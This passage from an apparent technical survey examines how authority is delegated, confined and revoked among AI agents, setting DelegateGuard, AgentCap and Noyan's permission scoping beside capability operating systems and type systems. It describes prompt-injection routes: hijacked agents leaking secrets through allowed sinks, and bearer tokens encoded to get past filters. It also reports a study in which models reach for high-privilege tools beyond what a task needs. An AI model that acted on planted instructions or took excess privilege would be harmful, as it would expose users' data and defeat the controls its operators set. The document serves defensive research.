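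The drop to 0.20 isn't evidence for delegation rules in particular. In a separate experiment with scripted agents, Tran-Truong and colleagues compared DelegateGuard with three simpler defences:

| Defence | Share of attacked runs that leaked | Share of harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Fixed list of allowed sinks | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Rules on which labels may reach which sinks | 0.20 | 1.00 |
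| Blocking any output that contains the secret | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| DelegateGuard | 0.20 | 1.00 |

A fixed list of sinks did just as well on this measure, but it let through ten other attempts that DelegateGuard stopped. In five of them, a worker tried to use an allowed sink after the user had cancelled the task. In the other five, a worker tried to send the wrong kind of data to an allowed sink.

### Leaks through a sink the grant allows

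All nine leaks in the conversation study came from code review, where the agent's job is to post comments that outsiders can read. An agent that follows a hostile instruction can put the details of an unpublished vulnerability into a comment, using only the rights it already has.

Proposition 1 in the DelegateGuard paper generalises this to any monitor that bases its decisions on the holder, purpose, labels, operation, sink and chain of parents, but ignores the message's content and length. If an active chain authorises a sink that outsiders can observe, then in some run the monitor permits secret content to leave through that sink.

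The proof takes three steps:

1. Since the sink is authorised, the monitor permits some harmless message m₀ with holder h, purpose p, operation o, labels L and sink s.
2. Replace m₀ with a secret m₁, and leave h, p, o, L, s and the chain as they were. The monitor doesn't look at the message, so it makes the same decision and permits m₁.
3. Someone watching s reads m₁.

Step 2 assumes that the secret can be sent under the same labels as the harmless message. In code review it can, because the reviewer needs the vulnerability's label to do the job. In other settings, a monitor with reliable labels might block the secret if it carried a label that the grant leaves out. In DelegateGuard's design, the software that fetches the data assigns the labels. However, its tests with a more adaptive attacker let the untrusted agent declare them, so the agent could drop a label and send the secret anyway.

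The proposition shows only where attenuation is not enough, although Tran-Truong and colleagues describe it as showing exactly where attenuation is enough. The claim that attenuation works elsewhere rests on a separate argument, that the monitor checks every action and every step in the chain. Their experiments fit both claims. In three more workflows with sinks that outsiders could read, 36 of 84 attacks leaked, and none did when the researchers treated every legitimate sink as internal.

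If customers can read queue Q, A has the same problem as the code reviewer. It needs to write tickets, and narrowing its "write Q" permission can't block a ticket that quotes a password from folder N while still allowing useful ones. The team also has to check the text of each ticket, or limit A to preset wording. In the comparison above, blocking every message that contained the secret stopped all the leaks but also four-fifths of the harmless tasks, because users often need to see the confidential material they asked about.

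### Signed chains in AgentCap

DelegateGuard looks up each grant in a table that its monitor controls. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) puts the grant into a signed token instead. A policy engine issues each token for one action on one resource, with an expiry time and a limit on the number of calls. In the paper's banking example, the token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call.

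An agent can delegate its token to another agent in the same session if the policy allows its type to delegate to the other's. For a parent with action a, resource r, budget b, expiry e and remaining depth d, the child's values must satisfy

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d.

The action and resource stay fixed because each token covers only one of each. DelegateGuard's grants cover sets of actions and resources, which delegation can make smaller.

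Each delegator signs the token it passes on. A gateway in front of the tools then checks the chain from the last token back to the first:

1. It verifies the delegator's signature on each step.
2. It compares each child's limits with a record of its parent's limits, made at the time of delegation.
3. It checks that nobody has revoked any token in the chain.
4. It verifies the policy engine's signature on the first token.

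The gateway also checks who is presenting the token and whether the token has any budget left. It can use the signatures to confirm that nobody has altered the limits, but it needs its own up-to-date records to check how many calls an agent has already made.

The rule b′ ≤ b compares one child with one parent. On its own, it would allow the double purchase in Zhou and Zhang's example, because two workers could each receive the supervisor's full budget. The gateway has to count all the workers' calls together to prevent this.

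AgentCap cut the success rate of planted instructions in all four of its main tests. On AgentDojo, a benchmark with 949 attacked cases, the rate fell from 45.63% to 5.09% with GPT-4o and from 33.23% to zero with GPT-5.4. On InjecAgent's 1,054 cases, it fell from 23.24% to 8.63% with GPT-4o and from 11.95% to zero with GPT-5.4. Each figure comes from one run. The agents' completion rate on ordinary tasks also fell, by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points.

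Those benchmarks test one agent at a time, so they don't measure delegation. AgentCap's good results on them come from its other checks, such as one that rejects a payment if the recipient's name appears only in untrusted text. The evidence on delegation comes from smaller scripted scenarios, in which AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated rights or reuse them in an unrelated session.

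### Agents that choose more powerful tools than they need

The rules above prevent a delegator from passing on more rights than it has, but someone still has to decide how many to withhold. If a model makes that choice, it matters how the model tends to choose, and one experiment gives some idea of this.

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, gave eleven models 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three low-privilege tools and three high-privilege ones, and any of the six could complete it. To look up one appointment, for instance, an agent could use a calendar reader or a tool with access to the whole workspace. The low-privilege tools sometimes returned temporary faults unrelated to permissions, such as a connection error. Yang and colleagues counted how often a model used a high-privilege tool within five turns while it still had a low-privilege one left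 to try.

Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of the tasks. Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, at 64.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

Failures made the models more likely to use high-privilege tools. GPT-5.2 began with a high-privilege tool in only 5 tasks. In 13 tasks it switched to a high-privilege tool after trying one low-privilege tool, and in 35 it switched after trying two. An attacker who could make narrow tools fail might therefore push an agent towards broad ones without planting any instruction, although the experiment didn't test this.

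Training models to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably help. It lowered the rate for one model from 68.8% to 62.5% and raised it for another from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed directly at the problem lowered the rate for Qwen3-8B, but only to 27.02% of tasks.

The models in this study chose tools for their own use, not rights for a sub-agent. But a model that turns to an administrator's tool after a connection error may well also give its sub-agents more rights than they need. A fixed template, such as the one that gives every formatter only "transform" and "transmit", avoids that risk for work that follows a known pattern.

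### When the first grant is too wide

Attenuation does not check whether the first grant is safe. If the user's grant includes the attacker's webhook, every later grant can include it too, and the monitor will approve the transfer.

When Tran-Truong and colleagues added a single external webhook to the first grant for convenience, 30 of the 45 attacks in DelegateGuard's tests succeeded. The other 15 failed only because they relied on already revoked grants.

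Attenuation can still limit the damage from such a mistake. If the orchestrator's grant contains the webhook but the formatter's doesn't, a hijacked formatter can't send anything there. *Delegation Without Trust* simulated 2,000 delegations among 8,100 possible actions. A hijacked sub-agent with its parent's full token could perform all 8,100, while one with a token cut down to its subtask could perform 1.5 on average. The simulation supplied the right grant for each subtask, so the result assumes well-chosen grants and doesn't show how to choose them. Both of the paper's authors work for a company that sells such controls.

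The first grant is also easier to check than the actions that follow, because the runtime can set it before the agent reads any hostile text. In DelegateGuard, a trusted program called the adapter derives this grant from a template for the workflow. The grant can include a new external sink only if the user confirms it or a rule from the organisation allows it. The user's confirmation helps only if they read the request first.

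Templates don't cover unfamiliar tasks. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) trained a small language model to predict from a task's description which of fifteen permissions the task needs. He used 600 invented tasks from six departments of a fictional company, 500 for training and 100 for testing. He weighted each permission from 1 to 3 by risk, so an agent that holds all fifteen has a total risk weight of 31.

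Limiting each agent to its department's permissions removed 27.9% of this weighted exposure. Adding the predictions for each task brought the reduction to 84.4%. Wrongful refusals also count toward the reduction, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. In the same test, 23% of tasks lacked at least one permission they needed. Before the experiments, Noyan had set two conditions for real use. Fewer than 10% of tasks could lack a needed permission, and precision, the share of granted permissions that were needed, had to average at least 0.90 across the fifteen types. No setting met both conditions.

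An agent that lacks a permission it needs has to stop or ask a person for it. If people start approving these requests without reading them, agents will end up with broad permissions again.

The predictor also reads natural language, and Noyan acknowledges that it will grant too much if an attacker has altered the task description. Suppose the team computes the first grant for B's sub-agent from the text of a ticket. If A copied a customer's e-mail into that ticket, the e-mail could contain a request for the right to change the address for error reports, and the predictor might grant it. Every later delegation would correctly narrow a grant that the customer had helped to write.

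Noyan's design therefore gives an agent only permissions that its department's fixed limit also allows. It can also remove dangerous combinations of permissions, such as reading a database and sending web requests. Without the predictor, the rules on combinations cut the weighted exposure of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but they also blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Nearly all of the blocked tasks needed only one permission of the forbidden pair, so a runtime could avoid most of these refusals by blocking an agent only when it tries to use the second.

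## Confining handles and revoking them

Attenuation limits the rights a delegated handle carries, but it doesn't stop the new holder from passing the handle on, and it doesn't let the delegator revoke it. In the release example, the sub-agent that may change C's timeout for ten minutes could pass its handle to another agent, and B might want to revoke the handle after five minutes.

A common criticism of capability systems is that nothing can stop a program from passing on a capability it has received (Fong 2006). Operating system designers responded by controlling which other programs a new program can reach in the first place.

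### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program, which Lampson calls a service, on private data. Access checks can keep the service away from the customer's other files, but the service needs its input and may leak it to the program's owner. A leak is harder to notice than a wrong answer because it usually leaves the customer no evidence. Lampson calls preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

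The service could store the data until the service's owner next called it, write it to a file in the owner's directory, give the owner access to a temporary file, or send the owner a message. It could also encode the data in its bill, in the pattern of its file locks, or in the load it put on the machine. The load is a covert channel, meaning one that nobody intended for communication.

Lampson's simplest rule was total isolation: a confined program makes no calls to any other program. He thought this impractical because even ordinary requests to the operating system count as calls. His transitivity rule allows calls, but the program's user must trust the called program not to leak or confine it too. By that rule, a team that confines an agent must also trust or confine every tool server the agent calls.

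A confined program must also retain no data between calls. An agent with long-term memory breaks this condition, since it can store one customer's data and repeat it in another customer's session.

### The constructor test

Most of the routes on Lampson's list require the service to hold a handle to something outside itself, such as a directory or a message channel. A capability system can therefore inspect a program's handles before the program starts. In KeyKOS a trusted program called a factory did this, and in EROS a similar program called a constructor. The test works as follows:

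1. A developer gives the constructor the program's code and the capabilities that each new copy should start with.
2. The constructor examines each capability. It accepts those that are read-only all the way down, such as weak capabilities to pages and nodes. It also accepts a capability to another constructor whose products pass the same test. Anything else is a hole.
3. A requester who wants a copy asks the constructor whether the copy will be confined.
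4. If the answer is satisfactory, the requester orders the copy and adds capabilities of its own, such as one for returning the result.

Each capability a confined program starts with is then either harmless or approved by the requester. *Confinement with endogenous verification* (Shapiro, 2005) explains that a capability for sending messages to another process fails the test for the same reason that the weak rule voids it.

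Miller and Shapiro compare a confined program to a pocket calculator. A customer who distrusts the manufacturer can still type in financial data, because no wires come out of the box. The manufacturer supplies the code and the customer supplies all the connections. If the manufacturer offered a calculation service that was already running, the customer couldn't tell what else it was connected to.

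The same distinction applies to agents. Suppose the team wants a vendor's agent to summarise folder N. The team's runtime can start a fresh copy of the agent with two handles, one for reading the text of N and one for returning the summary. If the vendor's package also includes a handle to the vendor's logging service, that handle is a hole. The connection to the language model is also a hole if the model runs on the vendor's servers, because every prompt goes there. The team can approve that hole, but should do so knowingly. If the team instead sends the text to an agent already running at the vendor, the team has no list of handles to inspect.

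Elsewhere in the same discussion, Shapiro says that the EROS shell, which starts programs for users, ran the test all the time. Most other programs didn't, because the test is transitive and the shell's check covered everything inside a program. Nearly all EROS programs were confined anyway. Shapiro thought the main benefit was that programmers began to design software that could run under confinement. But EROS was a research system that nobody deployed, so this doesn't show how much existing software would need rewriting.

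### What the EROS proof covers

In 2000, Shapiro and Samuel Weber published a proof that the constructor test works. It shows that if a confined program gains the power to change something outside itself, that power comes from a capability the requester supplied.

In outline, the argument resembles the induction for weak handles. At the start, every capability is harmless or approved, and no later step produces any other kind. Fetching through a weak capability yields only weak ones, any object the program creates belongs to the confined system, and a capability from outside can arrive only over a channel the requester approved.

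The proof assumes that the kernel behaves as the mathematical model describes. Shapiro reports that his group used model checking, an automated search through a program's possible states, to compare the real code with the model, but he accepts that bugs might remain. The proof also covers only overt communication, so a confined program might still leak data through a covert channel.

The guarantee does not cover the requester's own choices. If B starts a confined sub-agent and gives it a full handle to C, every change the sub-agent makes to C counts as authorised in the proof.

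### The right to grant in seL4

The constructor test applies to one new program, but in seL4, a small operating system kernel for embedded devices, the same question arises for a whole system of running programs. Elkaduwe, Klein and Elphinstone describe seL4's rules in *Verified Protection Model of the seL4 Microkernel* as a variant of take-grant without the take right. A capability can carry four rights: Read, Write, Grant and Create. A sender can pass on a capability only if it has Grant over the receiver, and it can remove rights from the copy it sends.

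In this model, x can leak to y if x holds a capability to y that includes Grant. To find out whether x could ever leak to y, an analyst takes these steps:

1. Connect two entities if either holds Grant over the other.
2. Put all entities that chains of such connections join into one group.
3. Check whether x and y are in the same group.

The proof shows that no kernel operation can connect two existing entities from different groups. If x and y start in different groups, x can never give y a capability, whatever programs run and however many objects they create. The proof assistant Isabelle checked the argument, which is about 2,000 lines long.

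Step 1 ignores the direction of each connection because rights can travel backwards along it, as they can through a drop box in take-grant. Elkaduwe and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring direction can raise false alarms in simple systems where no program can create objects or grant capabilities to itself.

*seL4 Enforces Integrity* (Sewell, Winwood and colleagues) proves two properties of the seL4 kernel's C code. An operator divides the system into labelled components and writes a policy listing the rights between them. *Authority confinement* means that no system call spreads authority beyond what the policy allows. *Integrity* means that a component's system calls change only what the policy lets that component change. The proof doesn't cover who can read what. It took about ten person-months.

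If one component can use Grant to send capabilities to another, the theorems require the two to share a label, so the proof offers no protection between them. One reason for this requirement is that the sender can place any capability in the receiver's table and may later be able to remove it.

Trusted components often break the condition. In Sewell and colleagues' example, a small manager program connects a terminal to one of two networks that must never exchange data. When the user switches networks, the manager deletes the old router (a large, untrusted copy of Linux) and starts a new one with access to the other network. The manager needs rights to both networks, so the theorems don't cover its actions and someone has to verify its code separately.

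If A and B exchange only text through queue Q, a policy like seL4's can keep them in separate components. If the team extends Q so that A can attach handles to tickets, A and B count as one component in the proof. Running the team's agent runtime on seL4 wouldn't change this. The kernel would protect other programs from the runtime, but the runtime would still have to separate the agents inside it.

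### Tokens in a model's context

Control over Grant is useful only if programs can't send capabilities as ordinary data. Shapiro holds that only systems that keep capabilities separate from data can confine them. A bearer token in a model's context is ordinary data, and the model can spell it backwards to get past a filter, so every permission to write text also lets the model grant access.

seL4 avoids this with numbers that index each program's own table, and an agent runtime's handle table gives the same protection. The table works only if the runtime determines for itself which agent is calling. Suppose a tool server takes the agent's name from an argument that the model fills in. Anyone who learns both the name and the number can then use the handle, so the two strings together amount to a bearer token. Sub-agents that share one table can also use each other's numbers.

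### Keeping the handle and acting for someone else

A holder that can't pass on a handle can still use it on another's behalf, as Alice did when she wrote to the password file for Bob. Miller and Shapiro call this acting as a proxy.

Suppose a contractor's agent, D, can read and write tickets in Q but has no access to folder N. D asks in a ticket for the contents of a file in N, and A posts them in a reply. D can repeat this to browse the whole folder. A's handle never leaves the runtime's table, and the table can't show whether A is reading the file for its own task or for D.

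So D can still access N through A, even though it can't use the identifier itself. Proxying is still less dangerous than a stolen token, which someone can use without further help from A. D's access lasts only while A keeps running, cooperating and holding its right to N, and the runtime can log and limit each read.

To prevent proxying, the team has to close the channel between A and D. Confinement does this for a new agent, which starts with only the channels the team approved, but it can't do so for an agent already running elsewhere with its own rights. Miller and Shapiro point out that Alice can't impose a policy on such a program if the policy requires taking away rights it already had. She can still make any new access she gives it revocable.

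### A forwarder with an off switch

David Redell described a way to do this in 1974. The owner creates a forwarding object, often called a caretaker, and a separate switch. In outline:

```
function makeRevocable(target):
    function forwarder(message, arguments):
        if target is none: refuse
        return target.call(message, arguments)
    function revoke():
        target = none
    return forwarder, revoke
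```

B gives its sub-agent the forwarder instead of the handle to C, and keeps `revoke`. While `target` refers to C, each message reaches C as if the sub-agent had sent it directly. After B calls `revoke`, the forwarder rejects every message. If the sub-agent has shared the forwarder with other agents, they all lose access at the same moment.

Several researchers nevertheless argued that capability systems can't support revocation. Miller and Shapiro reply that these researchers considered only permissions. The sub-agent never had permission on C, so in those terms B had nothing to revoke. After the revocation, the sub-agent still has its permission on the forwarder but loses its authority over C.

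The same distinction can mislead auditors. Paul Karger and Andrew Herbert proposed giving security officers a list of everyone with permission to use a compromised object. A list for C would leave out the sub-agent, because the sub-agent holds only the forwarder. A team that uses forwarders therefore needs a separate record of who received each forwarder.

Revocation can also happen during an operation. For speed, seL4 checks a thread's capability only when the thread starts to send a message, not when the send completes. Sewell and colleagues therefore treat a waiting thread as having authority in its own right. An agent runtime has the same problem with slow tool calls, and has to either cancel them on revocation or check the handle again before they take effect.

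The simple forwarder works only if its target, C, never gives callers a direct handle to itself. If C has a method that returns C, perhaps so that programmers can chain calls, the sub-agent can call it once and keep a direct handle that the switch doesn't affect.

### A membrane around every reference

A membrane closes this gap by wrapping every reference that crosses it, in either direction. All the wrappers share one switch:

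```
function membrane(root):
    active = true
    function wrap(x):
        if x is plain data: return x
        return function(message, arguments):
            if not active: refuse
            result = x.call(message, [wrap(a) for a in arguments])
            return wrap(result)
    function revoke():
        active = false
    return wrap(root), revoke
```

Suppose the team wants A to use folder N, and the read-write handle to C stored there, only during a release. The team gives A a wrapped folder, N′. During the release, A creates a listener, L, to learn about changes to C.

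| Step | On A's side | On the side of N and C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A calls N′.get("release") | The membrane calls N.get("release") |
| 2 | A receives C′ | N returns C |
| 3 | A calls C′.write("timeout", 30) | The membrane calls C.write("timeout", 30) |
| 4 | A calls C′.onChange(L) | The membrane calls C.onChange(L′) |
| 5 | L receives changed(C′) | C calls L′.changed(C) |
| 6 | The team calls `revoke` | |
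| 7 | A calls C′.write("timeout", 5), and the membrane refuses | C receives nothing |

With a simple forwarder around N, A would have received C itself in step 2, and its write in step 7 would have succeeded. Steps 4 and 5 show why the membrane also wraps arguments. If C had received L unwrapped, it could have called L to send A a direct reference to C.

An agent runtime can get the same effect by labelling entries in its handle tables. The runtime gives A's entry for N the label "release 12" and copies the label onto every handle that A fetches through that entry. If A passes one of these handles to B, the runtime also labels the entry in B's table. To revoke the access, the runtime deletes every entry with that label.

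Plain data crosses a membrane unchanged, so a token stored in N as text still works after step 6. A also keeps whatever it has already read. Its tickets stay in Q, so B may act on one an hour after the team revokes A's access.

### Grants that depend on other grants

Revoking a forwarder or membrane cuts off everyone who relies on it. A system that stores grants as separate records needs a rule for grants made by a holder who has since lost the right. For example, if the operator gives B the right to write to C, B gives the same right to a sub-agent S, and the operator then revokes B's grant, the system needs a rule for whether S can still write to C.

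| Rule | What happens to S | If the operator later restores B's right |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading revocation | S loses the right, and the system deletes B's grant to S | S needs a new grant |
| Persistent grants | S loses the right, but the system keeps B's grant on record | S regains the right automatically |
| Expiry alone | S keeps the right until its own deadline | Nothing changes for S |

DelegateGuard follows the first rule, since revoking a capability disables everything derived from it. seL4's revoke operation also follows it, using a tree in which the kernel records how each capability was derived.

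Persistent grants are convenient when an operator suspends B for maintenance, because B's sub-agents can resume work afterwards. They are a poor choice if an attacker has hijacked B, because every grant B made under the attacker's influence becomes valid again once the operator repairs B and restores its right.

A service that relies only on token expiry doesn't need to learn about revocations. But a hijacked sub-agent with a one-hour token can keep using it for the rest of the hour. Shorter lifetimes reduce this risk, though agents then have to renew their tokens more often.

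Under either of the first two rules, S could keep writing to C after B's removal if the operator had also given S that right directly. That is reasonable if the operator meant S to work independently, but it may surprise an administrator who expects B's removal to stop everything B set up.

### The history that revocation requires

If a second grant can preserve a participant's right after the first is revoked, the system has to store more than a list of who currently holds the right. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) work out how much more in *ResidualAuth*. Their model has a root, which always has every right, and N other participants. An edge i → j records that i granted a right to j, and a participant has the right if a path of edges leads to it from the root. Anyone who has the right may grant it to others or revoke grants they made.

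Two histories are equivalent if exactly the same future sequences of grants, revocations and uses would be valid after each. The *residual authorization state* is the information a system must keep to tell non-equivalent histories apart, which need not be a complete log.

Choi and colleagues prove that knowing who can reach whom isn't enough:

1. Number the participants v₀ to v_N, where v₀ is the root, and let each grant the right to the next. Everyone now has the right, and each participant can reach all later ones.
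2. Add any selection of shortcuts, which are grants that skip at least one participant. There are N(N − 1)/2 possible shortcuts, and none of them changes who can reach whom.
3. To find out whether the shortcut from vᵢ to vⱼ is present, revoke every other grant into vⱼ and let vⱼ try to use the right. The attempt is valid only if the shortcut exists.

Each selection of shortcuts therefore needs its own state, so one right requires at least 2^(N(N−1)/2) states, where N is the number of participants besides the root. With the operator, B and S, the only possible shortcut is the operator's direct grant to S, so there are two states. With ten participants besides the root, there are 45 possible shortcuts and about 35 trillion states, all with the same current permissions.

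The memory needed depends on the rules:

| Rules | Bits needed for r rights and N participants |
|---|---|
| No revocation | Proportional to rN |
| Revocation, with any number of grantors | Proportional to rN² |
| Cascading revocation, with at most Δ grantors per participant and right | Proportional to rNΔ log(eN/Δ) |

These amounts are small for a database. For 100 participants and one right, persistent grants need about 10,000 bits, or 1.25 kilobytes. Limiting each participant to one grantor saves memory, but S could then no longer hold its right from both B and the operator.

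The loss matters more when a system keeps only a summary. Suppose each shortcut is equally likely to be present or absent, and the system keeps at most b bits about m of them. If someone asks about one of these m shortcuts at random, the chance of a wrong answer is at least h⁻¹(1 − b/m), where h⁻¹ is the inverse of the binary entropy function for probabilities up to one half. If the summary keeps half the information (b = m/2), answers will be wrong at least 11% of the time, however capable the model that reads it.

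### Asking models to keep the history

Choi and colleagues also tested language models on pairs of invented cases. Both cases in a pair had the same current permissions and ended with the same revocation and request, but the request was valid in only one. A model got credit for a pair only if it answered both cases correctly.

Four open models first read an automatic extract of the events, limited to 256 tokens. Three of them got none of 16 pairs right, and the fourth got two. When a trusted service also reported whether the current request was allowed, the models got 15 or 16 pairs right. With a dummy service that had no information about the grants, every model scored zero.

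GPT-5.6 got 30 of 32 pairs right with the full history and none with the extract. The two extracts in each pair were identical, so the model could not have distinguished the cases from them, however well it reasoned.

In another test, two models maintained the record themselves. Each updated a memory of at most 1,024 tokens over eight rounds of new events, without being shown which revocation or request would follow.

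| Information at the time of the answer | Qwen3.6, correct pairs of 96 | Gemma 4, correct pairs of 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact record of grants | 94 | 88 |
| Full history | 90 | 86 |
| The model's own memory | 57 | 61 |

The exact record always fitted within the limit, so lack of space doesn't explain the lower scores. Some of Gemma's memories kept a grant but dropped the earlier grant it depended on. In other cases the memory was good enough but the answer was still wrong. For grants with expiry dates, 30 of Gemma's 32 pairs of memories passed a mechanical check, but Gemma answered only 15 of those 30 pairs correctly.

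The cases were artificial, the groups were small, and each open model ran only once, so the scores are weak evidence of how often a working agent would make such mistakes. The theorems don't depend on the models, but they assume that rights are independent of one another and that the system can authenticate every event.

A final experiment placed a check between Qwen's proposals and their execution, using an exact record of grants kept outside the model. Qwen attempted eight unauthorised actions in each of two separate runs of 128 cases, one with the check and one without. All eight took effect without the check, and none did with it. The check did not improve Qwen's own judgement, and Qwen got no pairs right in either run.

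## Ownership, borrowing and read-only references in type systems

The controls described so far act while agents are running, but a compiler can enforce some limits before the program starts. It does this through a type system, the rules by which it gives each value a type, such as "whole number" or "configuration", and rejects code that uses a value in a way its type doesn't allow. In some languages, the type of a reference also limits what its holder may do with it. If an agent runtime were written in such a language, the compiler could reject a function that should only read configuration C but contains a line that writes to it.

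### Two references to one object

References that lead to the same object are aliases. In this outline, `view` is a read-only alias of `config`:

```
config = new Config(timeout = 30)
view = readonly(config)
check(view.timeout)           // sees 30, which is within the limits
config.timeout = 5000
apply(view.timeout)           // applies 5000
```

Nothing wrote through `view`, so the read-only restriction held, but the program still applied a value it had never checked. In a real runtime, the fourth line might be in another file, or in a tool that runs at the same time.

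The holder of a read-only reference can see changes that others make to the object, which *Ownership Types*, a 2013 survey by Clarke, Östlund and colleagues, calls observational exposure. Nobody can change an immutable object through any reference. According to *Flexible recovery of uniqueness and immutability (Extended Version)* (2018), some people wrongly take "read-only" to mean "immutable".

Ownership types limit which references exist, reference immutability limits what a holder can do through a reference, and the languages Rust and Pony do some of both.

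### Ownership types

David Clarke, John Potter and James Noble introduced ownership types in 1998. Each object gets an owner when the program creates it, and its owner never changes. The owner is either another object or a shared context, often named `world`, that everything can reach. Objects therefore form a tree. An object may refer to the objects it owns, to objects that share its owner, and to objects further out in the tree, but not to anything inside another object.

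The owner is part of the type, in square brackets below. Suppose folder N owns configuration C:

```
class Folder[owner] {
    Config[this] config;              // each folder owns its configuration
    void setTimeout(int s) { config.timeout = s; }
}

Folder[world] n = new Folder();
Config[?] c = n.config;               // rejected: no owner fits here
n.setTimeout(5);                      // accepted
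```

Inside the class, `this` means the folder whose code is running. Code outside the class has no name for that owner, so a programmer can't write a type for the variable `c` there. Every chain of references from the program's variables to C must therefore pass through N, a property that Clarke and colleagues call owners-as-dominators.

This stops A from fetching C out of the folder, but it also stops B from holding C, because B is outside N too. The team would have to let B change C through N's methods, or give C a different owner.

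Ordinary programs run into the same difficulty. A list usually owns the links that hold its elements together. An iterator, a separate object that tracks a position in the list, needs a reference to a link, which the rule forbids. Later designs relaxed the rule. Owners-as-modifiers lets any object hold a read-only reference to an owned object, but allows changes only during a call to one of the owner's methods. A could then read C directly, but any write would have to go through N. Other designs let an owner lend out references for the length of one method call.

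The accepted line in the program shows a limit of ownership types. They control who has a reference to C, but anyone who holds N can call `setTimeout` and have N change C for them, so N can still be a confused deputy.

*The Usability of Advanced Type Systems* (2023) reports that ownership types never spread widely and that only the designers of each version evaluated it. Their programs show that the types can express real software, but not that other programmers would find them tolerable to use.

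### Reference immutability

Matthew Tschantz and Michael Ernst's Javari (2005) added read-only references to Java. ReIm (2012), by Wei Huang, Ana Milanova and colleagues, is a simpler system with the same purpose. Both leave the object changeable and restrict only what code may do through a particular reference.

The main rule concerns fields. When code reads a field, the compiler works out the type of the result from both the field's declaration and the reference that the code used. In ReIm, a field's declaration either follows the reference (ReIm's word is `polyread`) or is always read-only:

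| Reference to the object | Field that follows the reference | Field declared read-only |
|---|---|---|
| Mutable | Mutable | Read-only |
| Read-only | Read-only | Read-only |

A function that receives folder N as read-only therefore can't get a writable reference to C from it, if the field for C follows the reference:

```
void inspect(readonly Folder n) {
    mutable Config c = n.config;      // rejected
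    readonly Config d = n.config;     // accepted
    d.timeout = 5;                    // rejected
}
```

Like the weak rule in EROS, the bottom row of the table makes everything reached through a read-only reference read-only too. EROS applies its rule each time a program fetches a capability, whereas the compiler applies the table once and adds no work at run time. But the EROS kernel constrains every program on the machine, while the table constrains only code that has passed the checker.

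Javari makes an exception for fields that a programmer marks as changeable even through a read-only reference. This is useful for a cache that doesn't count as part of the object's real content. If a programmer marks the field for C this way, read-only access to N becomes shallow again, and the heading of `inspect` doesn't show it.

John Boyland objected to the whole approach in a 2006 article, *Why we should not add readonly to Java (yet)*. A read-only reference restricts only its holder. A class that hands out such references to its internal data stops outsiders from changing the data, but they can still watch it change and come to depend on what they see. Boyland found that solving some of the problems people hoped to solve with `readonly` also required a guarantee about the other references.

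His objection doesn't change whether A can write to C through N, which the table shows, but it does affect B. If B checks a new timeout through a read-only reference and then applies it, the types allow another part of the runtime to change the value in between.

### Shared and exclusive references in Rust

Rust is a widely used language for operating systems and other low-level software. Each value has one owner, and other code can borrow it for a time through a reference. At any moment, a value may have either any number of shared references, written `&`, or a single exclusive one, written `&mut`. The compiler rejects the program from the start of this section:

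```rust
let mut config = Config { timeout: 30 };
let view = &config;
check(view.timeout);
config.timeout = 5000;        // rejected: `view` is still in use
apply(view.timeout);
```

A borrow lasts until the program last uses the reference. Without the final line, `view` would no longer be in use at the assignment, and the program would compile.

The rule also catches conflicts within one call. In an example from *A Calculus for Borrowability* (Chen, Long and Xie, 2026), the compiler accepts `cat(&f, &f)` because `cat`, which joins the contents of two files, only reads them. It rejects `copy(&f, &mut f)` because the call would read and overwrite the same file at once.

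*Flexible recovery of uniqueness and immutability* describes Rust's ownership as a restricted form of owners-as-dominators, since every path to a value normally goes through its owner. Rust's ownership doesn't derive directly from ownership types, despite the similar name.

Reading through a shared reference normally gives another shared reference, so access is deep, as in ReIm. However, Rust's standard library includes types whose contents a program can change through a shared reference. Rust programmers call this interior mutability. One such type is `Mutex`, a lock around a value:

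```rust
struct Folder { config: Mutex<Config> }

fn inspect(n: &Folder) {
    n.config.lock().unwrap().timeout = 5;    // accepted
}
```

The lock makes threads take turns, so two can't change the configuration at the same time. But `inspect` still writes to the configuration through a shared reference to the folder. Its signature would be the same if the field were an ordinary `Config`, but the compiler would then reject the assignment. A reviewer therefore has to look inside `Folder` and the types of its fields to know whether `&Folder` is read-only.

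### Values that stand for files and other resources

Most of an agent's handles refer to things outside the program's memory, where a shared reference guarantees even less. In Rust's standard library, code can write to an open file through `&File`. The program's memory holds only the file's descriptor, and writing to the file doesn't change the descriptor. Chen and colleagues' `copy` example works because they invented a file interface in which writing requires an exclusive reference.

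A team can do the same for C by defining a type that keeps the handle in a private field and offers a `read` method but no `write`. The compiler will then reject any attempt to write through that type. The guarantee depends on the team choosing the right methods to include.

*Combining Type Checking and Formal Verification for Lightweight OS Correctness* (Ijaz, Boos and Zhong, 2025) describes Theseus, an operating system built largely this way. Theseus represents each resource as a Rust value, and programs can use the resource only through that value. For example, a `Pages` value represents a range of memory pages and has methods for reading and writing them only while its type records that they are mapped (ready for access). A program can transfer the value to a new owner, share it through a reference-counted pointer, or lend it.

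Ijaz and colleagues compare these values with capabilities and find that Rust supplies only some of what a capability system needs. Each resource has just one such value, so a program can't keep a powerful version while giving away a weaker one. Revocation needs an extra object between the holder and the resource, like Redell's forwarder.

They also report a bug in the original Theseus that the compiler couldn't have found. Rust guarantees that each `Pages` value has one owner, but not that two `Pages` values cover different pages. Two values could overlap, so the same memory could have two owners. They fixed this by formally verifying the functions that create these values. An agent runtime could make the same mistake by opening C twice and giving the two handles to different agents. The compiler wouldn't detect the aliasing, because each handle would be a separate value with one owner.

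### What other references may do in Pony

Pony is a language for programs made of actors, which run at the same time and communicate only by sending messages. Sylvan Clebsch, Sophia Drossopoulou and colleagues described its type system in 2015. Every reference carries one of six labels, known as reference capabilities. Each label limits what the holder may do and also what any other reference to the same object may do:

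| Label | The holder may | Others in the same actor may | Other actors may | Can the holder send it to another actor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `iso` | read and write | do neither | do neither | Yes, by giving it up |
| `trn` | read and write | read | do neither | No |
| `ref` | read and write | read and write | do neither | No |
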